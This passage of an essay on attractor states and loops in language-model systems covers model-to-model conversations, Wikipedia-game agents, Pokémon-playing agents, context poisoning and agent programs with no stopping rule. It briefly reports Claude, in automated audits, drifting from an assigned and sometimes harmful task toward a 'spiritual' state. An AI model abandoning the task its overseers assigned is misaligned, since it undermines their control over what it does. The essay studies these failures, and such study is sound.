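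Kaplanski grouped the states by similarity into 12 clusters and compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed run from the same starting text. About 40 inserted tokens, or two sentences, were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners. With more inserted text, the share leveled off near 67 percent. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time, because sampling is random. The inserted text therefore added at most about 32 percentage points. Off-topic text had hardly any effect on these loops.

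A run can also end in a different cluster for reasons other than the insertion, so Kaplanski counted the runs that changed cluster right after the insertion and checked where they ended. The result depended on how much of the transcript the program kept.

| Append loops: share of all runs that jumped and ended... | Last 12,000 characters kept | Full transcript kept |
|---|---|---|
| outside their original cluster | 36% with 400 tokens | 50% near 400 tokens, 75–80% by 1,500 |
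| in the cluster they had jumped to | about 16% with 5 to 400 tokens | 51% with 1,500 tokens, 32% with 2,000, 41% with 3,000 |

With the shorter memory, the inserted text usually dropped out of the context before the run ended, and few runs kept the changes it caused. But large insertions produced lasting changes when the model had the full transcript. The dip at 2,000 tokens mostly disappeared when Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, so it probably reflects runs that had not yet settled.

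In replace loops, almost any insertion seemed to work, mostly because the inserted text replaced the model's output and became the entire next state. When the model could read the inserted text but its own output still became the next state, only 12 to 32 percent of runs switched. In dialogs, 62 percent of runs ended in a different cluster after five tokens of off-topic text. That figure includes differences due to chance, so it can't show that the insertion caused a lasting change.

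These experiments support the idea of a basin, but only in a loose sense. Append loops often recover from a short insertion, but a third of undisturbed pairs also end up in different clusters. The clustering algorithm always produces 12 groups, so it may split a single basin into several clusters.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

A program can also connect two models so that each one's reply becomes the other's next message. Anthropic did this with two copies of Claude Opus 4 and described the results in its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models. The prompts were open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom".

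The copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence in 90 to 100 percent of conversations. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Many ended in Sanskrit words, emoji or messages containing little but a description of silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

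Later accounts often overstate how common the ending is. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* says it occurs in about 100 percent of open-ended conversations. Anthropic reported that 90 to 100 percent of conversations turned to consciousness, but said only that "most" turned to spiritual themes.

The pattern also appeared in Anthropic's automated audits, where another model gives Claude a task or role to carry out, sometimes a harmful one. Claude reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of these interactions. In one, it began by planning a criminal network and ended by writing short lines of Buddhist verse.

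When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other by then, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

### Where other models end up

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations between two copies of each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic stage in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The paper suggests that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than the character of a particular model. That would explain why it appears in models from four companies, but not why three models mostly avoided it, including one from Anthropic, where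 it was first reported. A Claude model rated each conversation's stage on a scale built around the spiritual ending, so the study is better at detecting that ending than others.

Other experiments in early 2026 found a wider range of endings. Researchers had many models each talk to a copy of themselves for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and frameworks and then keep revising them. Grok 4.1 Fast produced ecstatic strings of invented words. Claude Opus 4.5 examined its own honesty, said goodbye and then exchanged empty messages with its copy.

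Some conversations ended in exact cycles. Two copies of GPT-5.2, asked to talk about climbing, discussed how gyms grade their routes and ended up repeating the same short lines about grades being local.

The same researchers tested Olmo, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints, or snapshots of the model from different stages of training. After the stage in which Olmo learns to imitate example answers, its conversations locked into exact two-step loops between turns 2 and 11. In one, a copy said that as an AI it had no personal desires, the other thanked it for its understanding, and they repeated this exchange. After the next stage, which trains the model on comparisons between better and worse answers, the conversations included programming tutorials and fantasy stories that moved forward. In a version of Olmo trained to reason, four of five conversations from late in reinforcement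 learning faded into short messages about stillness. The details are uncertain because there were only five conversations per checkpoint, but the way conversations ended clearly changed with training.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such model-specific endings in debates. Seven models each debated 20 controversial topics against a copy of themselves for 20 turns. The researchers converted the final messages into embeddings and measured how far each model's endings lay from those of the most similar other model, relative to their own spread:

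$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \ne A}\, d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Here $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an ending of model A and one of model B, and $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of A's endings from their own center. Every model scored above one, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence of separate regions. But the score can't be below one. The average squared distance between two groups always equals

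$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centers of the groups. Two models with identical endings would score 2, and several models scored less than that. Gemini Flash, at 4.08, is a clearer case of separation. Better evidence comes from repeated runs. With different random seeds, selected models ended in similar regions again, and the models still separated when the researchers no longer assigned them opposing sides.

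Ko and Geiping then paired different models, which disturbs each one with messages its own copy would not have sent. They measured how far a model's ending moved toward its partner's usual ending, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 meaning all the way. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. An ending therefore depends on both participants, but some models shift much more than others.

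### A preference, or a pattern that the exchange amplifies

When two copies of a model talk freely, no user is steering, so the ending might be a sign of what the model prefers. The spiritual ending recurs across many conversations, and Claude reached it even from harmful tasks. Researchers told GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks or decision procedures, its usual subject, but by turn 22 it was offering a branching scheme for choosing a ten-minute task. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of its conversations, Claude described them as joyous, assuming it has experiences at all, and concluded that such interactions should continue.

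However, Claude describing a state as joyous doesn't show that it steers toward that state. Claude might say the same about many other warm conversations, and Anthropic isn't confident that such self-reports are informative. The option to stop gives better evidence because it involves a choice. Copies aiming for the spiritual stage would have had a reason to continue past turn seven, but they usually left before reaching that stage. Still, they may have preferred the early part of the conversation, or the offer of a way out may have prompted them to look for a natural ending.

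The alternative explanation is amplification. Ko and Geiping summarize a version by the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger form of the other's positive tendencies. If a small lean toward a theme grows by 10 percent per turn, it roughly doubles in seven turns and grows about 17-fold in 30. If it shrinks by 10 percent per turn instead, only 4 percent remains after 30. A small bias can therefore dominate a long conversation while hardly affecting a short one, which fits the early endings at turn seven. The result need not reflect either copy's preference, just as two polite people can each keep insisting that the other go first through a door when both would rather be inside.

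Amplification acts on an existing lean, though, and doesn't explain why Claude leans toward consciousness and gratitude while GPT-5.2 leans toward procedures. Such a consistent lean could itself be a weak preference. Not every tendency grows, either. When Ko and Geiping had copies of a model discuss controversial topics without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model and did not become steadily more extreme.

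The two explanations are therefore compatible if they apply to different parts of the conversation. Training gives a model a tendency, which may or may not be a preference, and the exchange strengthens it far beyond what the model would show alone. Olmo's loop of stock phrases is hard to explain as a preference for that exchange, since each phrase is just a routine reply to the other. Claude's early shift to discussing consciousness is better evidence of a preference than the pages of emoji that follow.

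The *lost control* reading fits the audits in which Claude drifted from an assigned task, whatever the cause, but it doesn't apply to most of these conversations, because nobody had assigned the models a result to reach.

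## Agents that return to the same Wikipedia pages

In the Wikipedia game, a player starts on one article and has to reach another by clicking only links. The game has a stated target, unlike an open-ended conversation, so an observer can check at each step whether an agent is still trying to reach it.

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, had more than 20 language models play the game on a fixed copy of 549,232 pages. At each step, the prompt gives the model the current page, the target, a list of the pages visited so far and up to 50 links. If a page has more links, the program keeps the 50 that lead closest to the target and shuffles them. The model therefore always has at least one link that brings it a step closer. A model that hasn't reached the target after 30 steps loses.

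The difficulty depends on the length of the shortest path, which is 3 or 4 links in the 200 easy games, 5 or 6 in the 150 medium games, and 7 or 8 in the 100 hard games.

| Games won | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96% | 70% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 | 95% | 66% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5% | 56% | 18% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% | 55% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5% | 45% | 7% |
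| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39% | 7% |

More steps would probably not have helped much. When Gemini 3.1 won a hard game, it took about 13 steps on average, and Llama 3 70B's success rate leveled off well before step 30. The ICML 2026 listing for *LLM-WikiRace* still gives Gemini 3.1's 29 percent as the best score on hard games. These models are older than the leading ones now in use, which may do better.

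### How often agents loop, and how often they recover

Ziomek and colleagues count a game as containing a loop if the agent visits any page more than once, and as a recovery if the agent then wins. Gemini 3 looped in 13 percent of easy games and recovered in 62 percent of those. Kimi K2 and Llama 3 70B each looped in 73 percent of medium games, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29 percent of those games and Llama in 17 percent. In hard games, nearly all models looped in more than 80 percent of games, and the highest recovery rates were 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10 percent for Gemini 3.

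According to the main text, Opus 4.5 won only 1 percent of the hard games in which it looped, but this doesn't fit the paper's other figures. It looped in more than nine out of ten hard games, so at that rate it could have won at most about 9 of the 100, even if it had won every game without a loop. The results table lists 18 wins. The 12 percent recovery rate in the appendix does fit, since it implies about 11 wins with a loop and 7 without.

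Across models, those that looped in 10 more games out of 100 won about 10 fewer. A regression of success rate on the share of games with a loop gave a coefficient of −1.02 (95 percent confidence interval −1.13 to −0.91). The coefficient would be exactly −1 if models lost every game with a loop and won every other game.

The individual results come close to this. In easy games, Gemini 3's percentages work out to 26 games with a loop and 16 recoveries, which leaves 10 games where it looped and didn't recover. It lost 10 easy games in total, so it looped in every game it lost.

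But the game's rules produce much of this relationship. A lost game always runs for 30 steps, so an agent can only lose without looping if it opens 31 different pages and none is the target. A won game may end in five steps, which leaves little chance to revisit a page. Harder games also make both loops and losses more likely. The coefficient therefore doesn't measure how many games agents lost because they looped.

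The definition of a loop is also so broad that it includes going back once from an unpromising page, which is a sensible way to search. Gemini 3's recoveries in easy games suggest that some of its loops were this sort of backtracking. *TIDE* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts a cycle only if the agent immediately repeats the same sequence of states and actions. Going from page A to B and back to A wouldn't count, but doing it twice in a row would.

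By that measure, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent at most 0.2 percent of their actions in loops across five simpler environments, including Sudoku and a simulated web shop. Small models looped far more, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct reaching 32 percent in a game about crossing a frozen lake. DeepSeek R1 failed 62 percent of the shopping tasks with hardly any loops, so capable agents can fail without repeating themselves.

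### Noticing a loop without leaving it

Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, half of them won and half lost, to see what models write when they loop. Both models usually noted in their reasoning that they had returned to a page, but they often kept alternating between the same pages.

In one easy game, Gemini 3 had to get from "Luminogram", a photographic technique, to "Ionides", a family of art collectors in London. It reached the Parthenon page at step 9 and chose Athens. At step 15 it was back at the Parthenon and chose Athens again for much the same reasons, without mentioning the earlier visit. When it returned at step 26, it wrote that the Athens link kept leading to loops, chose Ephesus instead and eventually won.

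In a hard game, the same model had to reach Rojhuwas, a village in northern India. By step 8 it had found the right area, and it spent most of the remaining steps alternating between the pages for Bawal and Rewari. On the Rewari page, it reasoned that Rojhuwas is in the Bawal subdistrict, so it clicked on Bawal. On the Bawal page, it found no link to the village, so it clicked on Rewari, the district headquarters, to look for a list of villages. It also visited three other pages but returned to the same pair. The working definition of a limit cycle requires a return after a detour, although no experimenter imposed the detours here.

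Opus 4.5 got stuck in the same game on the page for the town of Beri, which had only two links, one to the fruit "Berry" and one back to "Beri". After clicking on "Beri" repeatedly, it wrote that it had already been there three times and that this seemed like a loop, then clicked on "Beri" again. It chose the fruit at the next step but never reached the village.

The paper's appendix describes loops in hard games as "blind", which seems to contradict the finding that models notice them. Its evidence is how often agents returned to their most visited page, an average of 7.1 visits per hard game for GPT-5 Nano. But Opus 4.5's clicks on "Beri" show that a model can write that it is in a loop and still return to the same page, which raises the count. However, the evidence that models notice their loops comes from 36 games by two of the strongest models, so weaker ones may well loop without noticing.

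The prompt may be one reason that noticing a loop doesn't end it. It lists the pages visited but not the model's earlier reasoning. The model is told to choose a link that leads closer to the target, but not that it has a 30-step limit or that it should avoid returning to a page. When the agent returns to Bawal, the page, target and links are the same, and only the history is longer. The same argument for clicking on Rewari still applies, and nothing in the prompt weakens it.

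A false belief can have the same effect. In another game, Opus 4.5 had to reach Sječevac, a Croatian village that it believed was in Serbia. After about a dozen steps, mostly on pages about Serbian towns, it happened to reach the page for Croatia, but then clicked back to Serbia. As with the seahorse emoji, the model kept correcting its position based on a mistaken belief that it never revised.

Seeing its own history may keep an agent repeating similar choices. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models chose which experiments to run next, given the results so far. The reasoning models wrote about exploring in 92 percent of their reasoning traces, yet they mostly chose experiments similar to those already in the prompt. How strongly a model stated its intention to explore was unrelated to how new its choices were.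 When the researchers removed the history from the prompt, the models explored again.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a simpler version of this in a game where an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options with unknown rewards. A model with 2 billion parameters tended to repeat whichever option appeared most often in its context, even when its reward was low. This resembles the way repeated sentences reinforce themselves. A 27-billion-parameter model did not show this tendency, but it stuck to the best option it had already tried.

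Agents can also fail to act on a decision to stop. In one run described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the agent wrote that it was giving up and then kept saying so. The paper also reports that one model made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9 percent of its runs, and another did so in 12.4 percent.

### Noise as a remedy for action loops

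If the same information keeps leading an agent to the same action, changing the information might break the loop. Zenkri and Brock (2026) found some evidence for this in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, using a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox. It has four movable parts, and whether each one can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent chooses one part at a time and has 20 attempts to move the part that opens the box.

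OpenAI's o1 model first solved the puzzle through a robot arm. It succeeded in 80 percent of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the positions, but it took 11 steps to reach that rate with images and 15 with the description. It also misread the result of its action in about 22 percent of steps with images, compared with 5 percent with the description. Zenkri and Brock suspected that these mistakes helped the model.

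A simulation with GPT-4o tested this by sometimes reporting the opposite of what an action had done. With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23 percent of trials. When 40 percent of the reports were false, it solved the puzzle in about two-thirds of trials, 2.85 times as often. With still more false reports, the success rate fell.

Trials with false reports also had fewer *action loops*, which the paper defines as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. About 80 percent of trials with accurate reports contained a loop, and the share was about 26 percent lower at the best noise level. Loops and success were negatively correlated (−0.69). A failed attempt leaves the puzzle unchanged, so an accurate report gives the agent no reason to try something else, but a false report may.

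The drop in loops can explain at most about 60 percent of the improvement, even if every trial with a loop failed and every other trial succeeded. Success rose by about 43 percentage points, while the share of trials with a loop fell by 20 to 26. Shorter loops might explain some of the rest, but the measure wouldn't show them because it records only whether a trial contains a loop.

The measure also counts chance repetition. Four parts allow only 4³ = 64 possible sequences of three actions, and an agent choosing at random would repeat one of them in roughly three-quarters of trials that ran for all 20 steps. Failed trials run longest, so, as in the Wikipedia game, failure itself produces more loops. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that loops caused the failures.

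Control engineers use disturbances in a similar way. When friction makes a valve stick, its controller may push harder until the valve jumps too far, then push it back until it overshoots the other way, and repeat the cycle. Adding a small, rapid vibration, called *dither*, to the control signal keeps the valve from sticking and can stop the oscillation.

But dither is small enough that the controller still knows roughly how far off it is, and the noise in the lockbox experiment was not. If an action is equally likely to succeed or fail, an accurate report of the result carries one bit of information. A report that is false 40 percent of the time carries

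$$1 + 0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.6\log_2 0.6 \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}$$

The agent therefore did best when each report contained almost no information about its latest action. The noise may have helped by making the agent's choices more random, and choosing at random is a reasonable strategy with only four parts to try. Running the simulation with an agent that picks parts at random would show how much of the improvement comes from randomness.

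Sampling randomizes a model's choice of tokens, but it may not randomize the model's actions enough. A model can word its reasoning differently each time and still choose the same part or link. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models have difficulty acting randomly even when they can identify that they should, so the randomness may have to come from outside the model.

Noise would probably help less in the Wikipedia game. A random click could get an agent out of the Bawal–Rewari loop, but the agent would still need to work out a better route. With up to 50 links per page, random clicks have almost no chance of following a path of seven or eight links.

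### Whether the agent still wants to reach the target

The loops in the Wikipedia game fit the *lost control* reading well. At step 21 of the Rojhuwas game, Gemini 3 was still naming the right village and district and explaining each click as a way to get there. If Bawal and Rewari had been its real goal, it would have had no reason to keep looking for a list of villages. Gemini 3's stated reasons aren't conclusive evidence of its goal, but here they match its clicks, which stayed close to the target.

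Blocking the repeated action is another way to test this. In *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026) stopped agents from returning to any page they had already visited, although their purpose was to prevent loops. The best models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, then reached the target about as often as human players, though in more steps, as we would expect from agents that were still trying to reach it. However, Hickey and colleagues didn't run the same models without the block, so it's unclear how much it helped.

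The results also suggest that preventing loops doesn't make an agent search well. The number of extra steps the models took was consistent with a geometric distribution, which arises when the chance of success is the same at every step. The models seem to have kept trying new pages without learning much from the ones that failed. The human games didn't fit a geometric distribution.

Knowing more about Wikipedia would solve only part of the problem. Ziomek and colleagues asked models whether one page links to another, and the answers predicted fairly well how often ordinary models won. But reasoning models won up to 20 percentage points more often than ordinary models with similar knowledge, so planning matters too.

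The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the best link from a given page. Its success rate rose from 22.5 to 67.5 percent in easy games and from 1.3 to 4.6 percent in medium ones, but it won no hard games. Each training example started on a new page and rewarded a single click, so the training never included finding another route after the first failed.

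## Pokémon players that repeat moves or chase an item that does not exist

The Wikipedia game stops after 30 clicks, but a language model needs thousands of steps, and sometimes more than a hundred thousand, to finish one of the early Pokémon games. In these games, the player explores a fictional region, trains creatures to fight, collects eight badges and becomes champion. The record of all those steps is usually too long for the model's context, so the agent has to rely on notes about what it has done and what it plans to do next. Agents have repeated the same moves for hours, and have also spent hours on well-organized plans that could not work.

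### How Gemini played

In March 2025, Joel Zhang, a software developer who doesn't work for Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played Pokémon Blue. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the model, describes his setup (Gemini Team, 2025). Zhang's *harness*, the program around the model, gave it screenshots and text taken from the game's memory. The text mattered more, since the model played about as well when Zhang removed the images for part of the game.

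The agent's notes had several parts:

- The harness stored the model's actions in the context. Every 100 turns it cleared them and kept a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again.
- The model kept a list of three main goals and several lesser ones, such as contingency plans.
- Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and criticized the play.
- A map in text form recorded each explored tile and how often the character had visited it.

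The first run took 813 hours and, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), 106,505 steps. A second run took 406.5 hours, with a newer version of the model and a harness that Zhang no longer changed.

### Repeating old moves

When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model accepts more than a million tokens, so the repetition began at around a tenth of its capacity. This resembles the self-reinforcement of repeated sentences, although nobody examined the mechanism here.

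The Gemini Team calls the observation anecdotal and does not report how often it happened. The map and the summaries both grow during a run, so the longest contexts probably came late in the game, when the puzzles are also harder. Context length may therefore not be the only cause.

A maze in the Rocket Hideout, where some floor tiles send the character sliding, provides somewhat better evidence. The main agent had great difficulty with it, but the harness's pathfinder helper, which was the same model with its own prompt, solved it in one attempt. The Gemini Team reports that the model can do this when the context isn't too long. But the helper's prompt also told it to simulate a path-finding algorithm and check the result, so context length wasn't the only difference.

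The puzzle's layout also makes repetition more likely. The staircase the player needs is just to the south, but the only way there is a long detour. An agent that always heads toward the target keeps arriving at the same dead end. The Gemini Team calls this kind of layout a "topological trap" and found others like it elsewhere in the game.

### The search for the TEA

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants a special item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini still concluded several times that it needed the TEA, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

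This failure differs from copying old moves because the actions could vary, though they all served the same purpose. The model had mixed up two versions of the game, and its plan would have been correct in FireRed.

For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as someone new to the game and to disregard prior knowledge of events and item locations. The model then avoided several mistakes based on other Pokémon games. The Gemini Team thinks the instruction probably helped but may also have kept the model from using accurate knowledge.

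### How a false statement sustains itself

The Gemini Team uses the term *context poisoning* for what happens when misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries. It can take a very long time to undo. In this harness, it probably works roughly like this:

1. The model writes that the guard wants TEA and adds "find the TEA" to its goals.
2. When the harness clears the last 100 turns, the summary keeps the claim but may leave out the failed searches, which were the evidence against it.
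3. The model reads the goals and the summary, goes on searching, and bases its next summary on the last one.
4. The critic reads the same context and may accept the claim too. The Gemini Team names the critic as one source of these fixations.

A made-up example shows why it matters that the claim is in several places. Suppose each copy independently has a 50 percent chance of dropping out at every summary, and any copy that survives restores the others. A single copy lasts two summaries on average, or 200 turns. With three copies, the chance that all of them drop out at the same summary is one in eight, so the claim lasts eight summaries on average, or 800 turns. At the first run's pace of about 131 steps an hour, that is about six hours instead of an hour and a half.

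The Gemini Team describes context poisoning as highly related to the looping in long contexts. In both cases, text already in the context makes similar text likely. A looping agent copies a move, while an agent with a poisoned context copies a statement and can change its moves as long as they fit that statement. The statement behaves rather like a fixed point, because each summary reproduces it while the rest of the state changes.

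A false statement can also lead directly to repeated moves. In one of the Gemini Team's examples, the model proposed walking into a house and out again on the chance that a guard would have moved. If the guard is still there, the same reasoning would support another try.

A single false note can keep a model stuck. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) describes a small model that wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It followed the note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the developer abandoned the run. He then added a rule to the prompt that the model should treat notes as past guesses and retest any note about being stuck.

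### Fainting on purpose

If all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out", loses half their money and wakes up at a Pokémon Center, where the team recovers. Gemini sometimes blacked out on purpose instead of trying to walk out of a difficult place. The Gemini Team attributes this strategy to context poisoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived at a similar strategy in Pokémon Red, the companion version of Blue, on a stream that David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, had started shortly before Zhang's. Hershey's harness gave the model fewer aids. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), a viewer's first-hand account, reports that Claude took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, a multi-level cave, in the second run. It tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, felt its way along solid walls, and kept taking the route that looked closer when the longer one was correct. Later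 it failed to work out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It walked in circles, kept entering the same buildings, and wrote that the game might be broken. Hershey abandoned the run after 35,000 actions.

For the third run, Claude had a better memory system, with files it could write, edit and archive. It lost a battle in Mt. Moon and woke up at the Pokémon Center before the cave. It wrongly concluded that it had come out on the far side, and deleted its notes on the route.

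From then on, whenever Claude found itself in the cave, it believed it had gone backwards. It let its whole team faint at least eight times in a row to leave. Each time, it woke up at the Center it believed was past Mt. Moon, so it thought it had succeeded. A critic instance supported this belief. Claude then looked for the road to the next city, found only the cave, and started again. It eventually got through the cave.

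This is a corrective oscillation. The set point was the far side of Mt. Moon, the error was being in the cave, and each correction returned Claude to a place where the only way forward led back into the cave. The fault was in the measurement, as with the thermostat that has a lamp next to its sensor. Better memory didn't prevent the oscillation, and may have made it worse by preserving the false belief.

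### Finding a way out

Long periods without progress don't always involve a loop. On a slope called Cycling Road, the game pushes the character south unless something is in the way. Two of its tiles have obstacles on every side except the north. A person can escape by pressing buttons quickly, but Zhang's harness put a delay between presses.

Gemini landed on one of these tiles. Over four hours, it tried to leave by walking, using an item called Escape Rope and using a move called DIG, none of which work there. Then it tried FLY, which takes the player to any town they have already visited, and escaped. The Gemini Team argues that the idea to use FLY can't have come from training data, because nobody could get trapped like this in the normal game. The situation was new, but any guide to the game explains what FLY does.

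The game blocked the agent's action, which was in effect the blocking test, and the agent looked for other ways to get the same result. That fits the *lost control* reading.

Claude Opus 4.5 got out of a similar impasse in late 2025 by leaving the problem alone. It had to enter a gym, a building where the player fights for a badge, but the path was blocked by a tree that the player removes with a move called CUT. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, the model spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling the gym. It correctly associated CUT with getting in, but tried to cut through the roof.

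The tree was visible on the screen, but Claude was looking for an open path and walked past it. It eventually gave up and did something else. When it returned over 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. By then its context may no longer have contained the failed search, which would fit Gemini's trouble with long histories. However, one episode isn't enough to establish this.

### Later models, and what the setup contributes

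Later models finished in far fewer steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* (2025) reports that GPT-5 took 6,470 steps and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, took 18,184. GPT-5.1 then finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours.

But these numbers reflect both the model and its harness. One step can contain several button presses in one harness and fewer in another. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) also shows that Gemini received a text map and more detailed screen labels than Claude. According to the same post, Zhang was still changing the harness during the first run. For example, he added a helper for boulder puzzles after Gemini had solved two of the four in Victory Road, the game's last cave, and had slowed down on the others.

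Different models perform very differently in the same harness. In Zhang's harness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find paths much simpler than those 2.5 Pro could find. He later had Gemini 3 Pro race 2.5 Pro through Pokémon Crystal. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory* reports that 3 Pro won the game with all 16 badges, while 2.5 Pro collected only four.

There is less evidence on how the same model does in different harnesses. *Research Notes* (2025), by someone who ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in a basic version of Claude's harness, concludes that results depend heavily on the tools provided. We can't tell how much from the two Gemini runs, because the second used both a newer model and a finished harness.

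Claude's stream is a better guide to the models themselves because its harness stayed fairly simple. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) recounts the later runs. Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in an office building because it treated items on the ground as worthless, and one of them was the key it needed. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road but didn't recognize the switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 recognized them and finished the game in May 2026.

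Hershey had given Opus 4.7 two new tools, one for zooming in on the screen and one for storing screenshots. The post's writer doubts that they were decisive, and Hershey had by then removed other aids, including the critic. Opus 4.7 also seemed quicker to notice that it was failing and try something else, though the writer couldn't put a number on this. As a result, it sometimes abandoned puzzles it could have solved. Nobody ran the older models in the newer harness, so the effects of the model and the tools can't be separated.

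A month later, the harness mattered much less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, with no map, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run* describes a test with a similar harness and published logs. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40, and the developer stopped the run at 2,000 turns.

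The logs also show that the model relied on prior knowledge of the game. His prompt told it to trust only the screen and its own notes, but it wrote about an item called Oak's Parcel 141 turns before the item appeared. The same kind of knowledge had led Gemini to look for the TEA, which didn't exist in the game it was playing. The TEA does exist in FireRed, so there the knowledge would help.

At the other extreme, a harness can supply most of the planning. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, describes Jev as a system that only picks from a list of choices and isn't a language model. Jev finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 helping it when it got stuck. Mathiesen acknowledges in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, the project's own page, that Jev needed a guide to determine where to go next.

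Agents can now complete longer and less linear games too. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that four Gemini 4 Argon agents completed Minecraft in October 2026, in just over a day of play, and wrote 2,783 small programs to do it.

### A wrong belief, a wrong intermediate goal and a wrong final goal

Gemini's final goal was to finish the game, and getting past the guard was a sensible step toward that. It spent hours on a wrong intermediate goal, finding the TEA, only because it falsely believed the guard wanted it.

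An intermediate goal can also be wrong without any false belief about the game. According to a comment on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, earlier Claude models used DIG to leave a cave when they became confused. DIG got them out as expected, but leaving reset the puzzles inside, so the goal of getting out conflicted with the goal of finishing.

An agent with a wrong final goal would not be trying to finish the game. An agent can acquire such a goal if it is rewarded for points rather than for reaching the end.

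Telling the agent the truth would help to separate these cases.

| What is wrong | Example | Likely response to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The guard wants TEA | Buys him a drink and moves on |
| Intermediate goal | Get out of the cave | Stays, once it sees that leaving loses progress |
| Final goal | Own the TEA for its own sake | Keeps looking, even with the way past the guard open |

The correction has to cover every copy of the false claim. If someone told Gemini that there was no TEA but left "find the TEA" in its goals and summaries, it might resume the search after the next summary. The cause would be context poisoning, even though the behavior would look like the result of a wrong final goal.

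Nobody ran this test on Gemini. The closest is the second run, in which Zhang kept the final goal the same but told the model to distrust its memory of the game. Gemini made fewer detours of this kind in that run. It also finished both runs, so each time it must have brought the guard an ordinary drink and continued.

The *lost control* reading fits Gemini's search for the TEA better than the coherent off-target reading does, because Gemini searched for the TEA only as a way past the guard.

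## Agent programs with no effective stopping rule

How long an agent can run depends on the program around the model. In the Wikipedia game, the program ended each run after 30 clicks, whatever the model wrote. Other programs have no such rule, so a loop can continue until someone notices or the money runs out.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this failure an *infinite agentic loop*. They define it as a feedback path in an agent program that repeatedly triggers costly actions, or actions that add to the stored state, without an effective limit. The definition depends on what the code allows, so a program can have this fault and still finish normally every time because the model's output happens to end the loop.

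### A program that continues while the model asks for tools

Their main example is a function in an open-source project called Bisheng, which lets a model search the web. It works like this:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. The reply comes with a label that gives the reason the model stopped writing, such as a request to use a tool.
3. If the model asked for a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
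4. The program goes back to step 1 if the label is missing or indicates a tool request.

The loop ends when the model replies without asking for a tool. Nothing in the function limits the number of rounds or the time.

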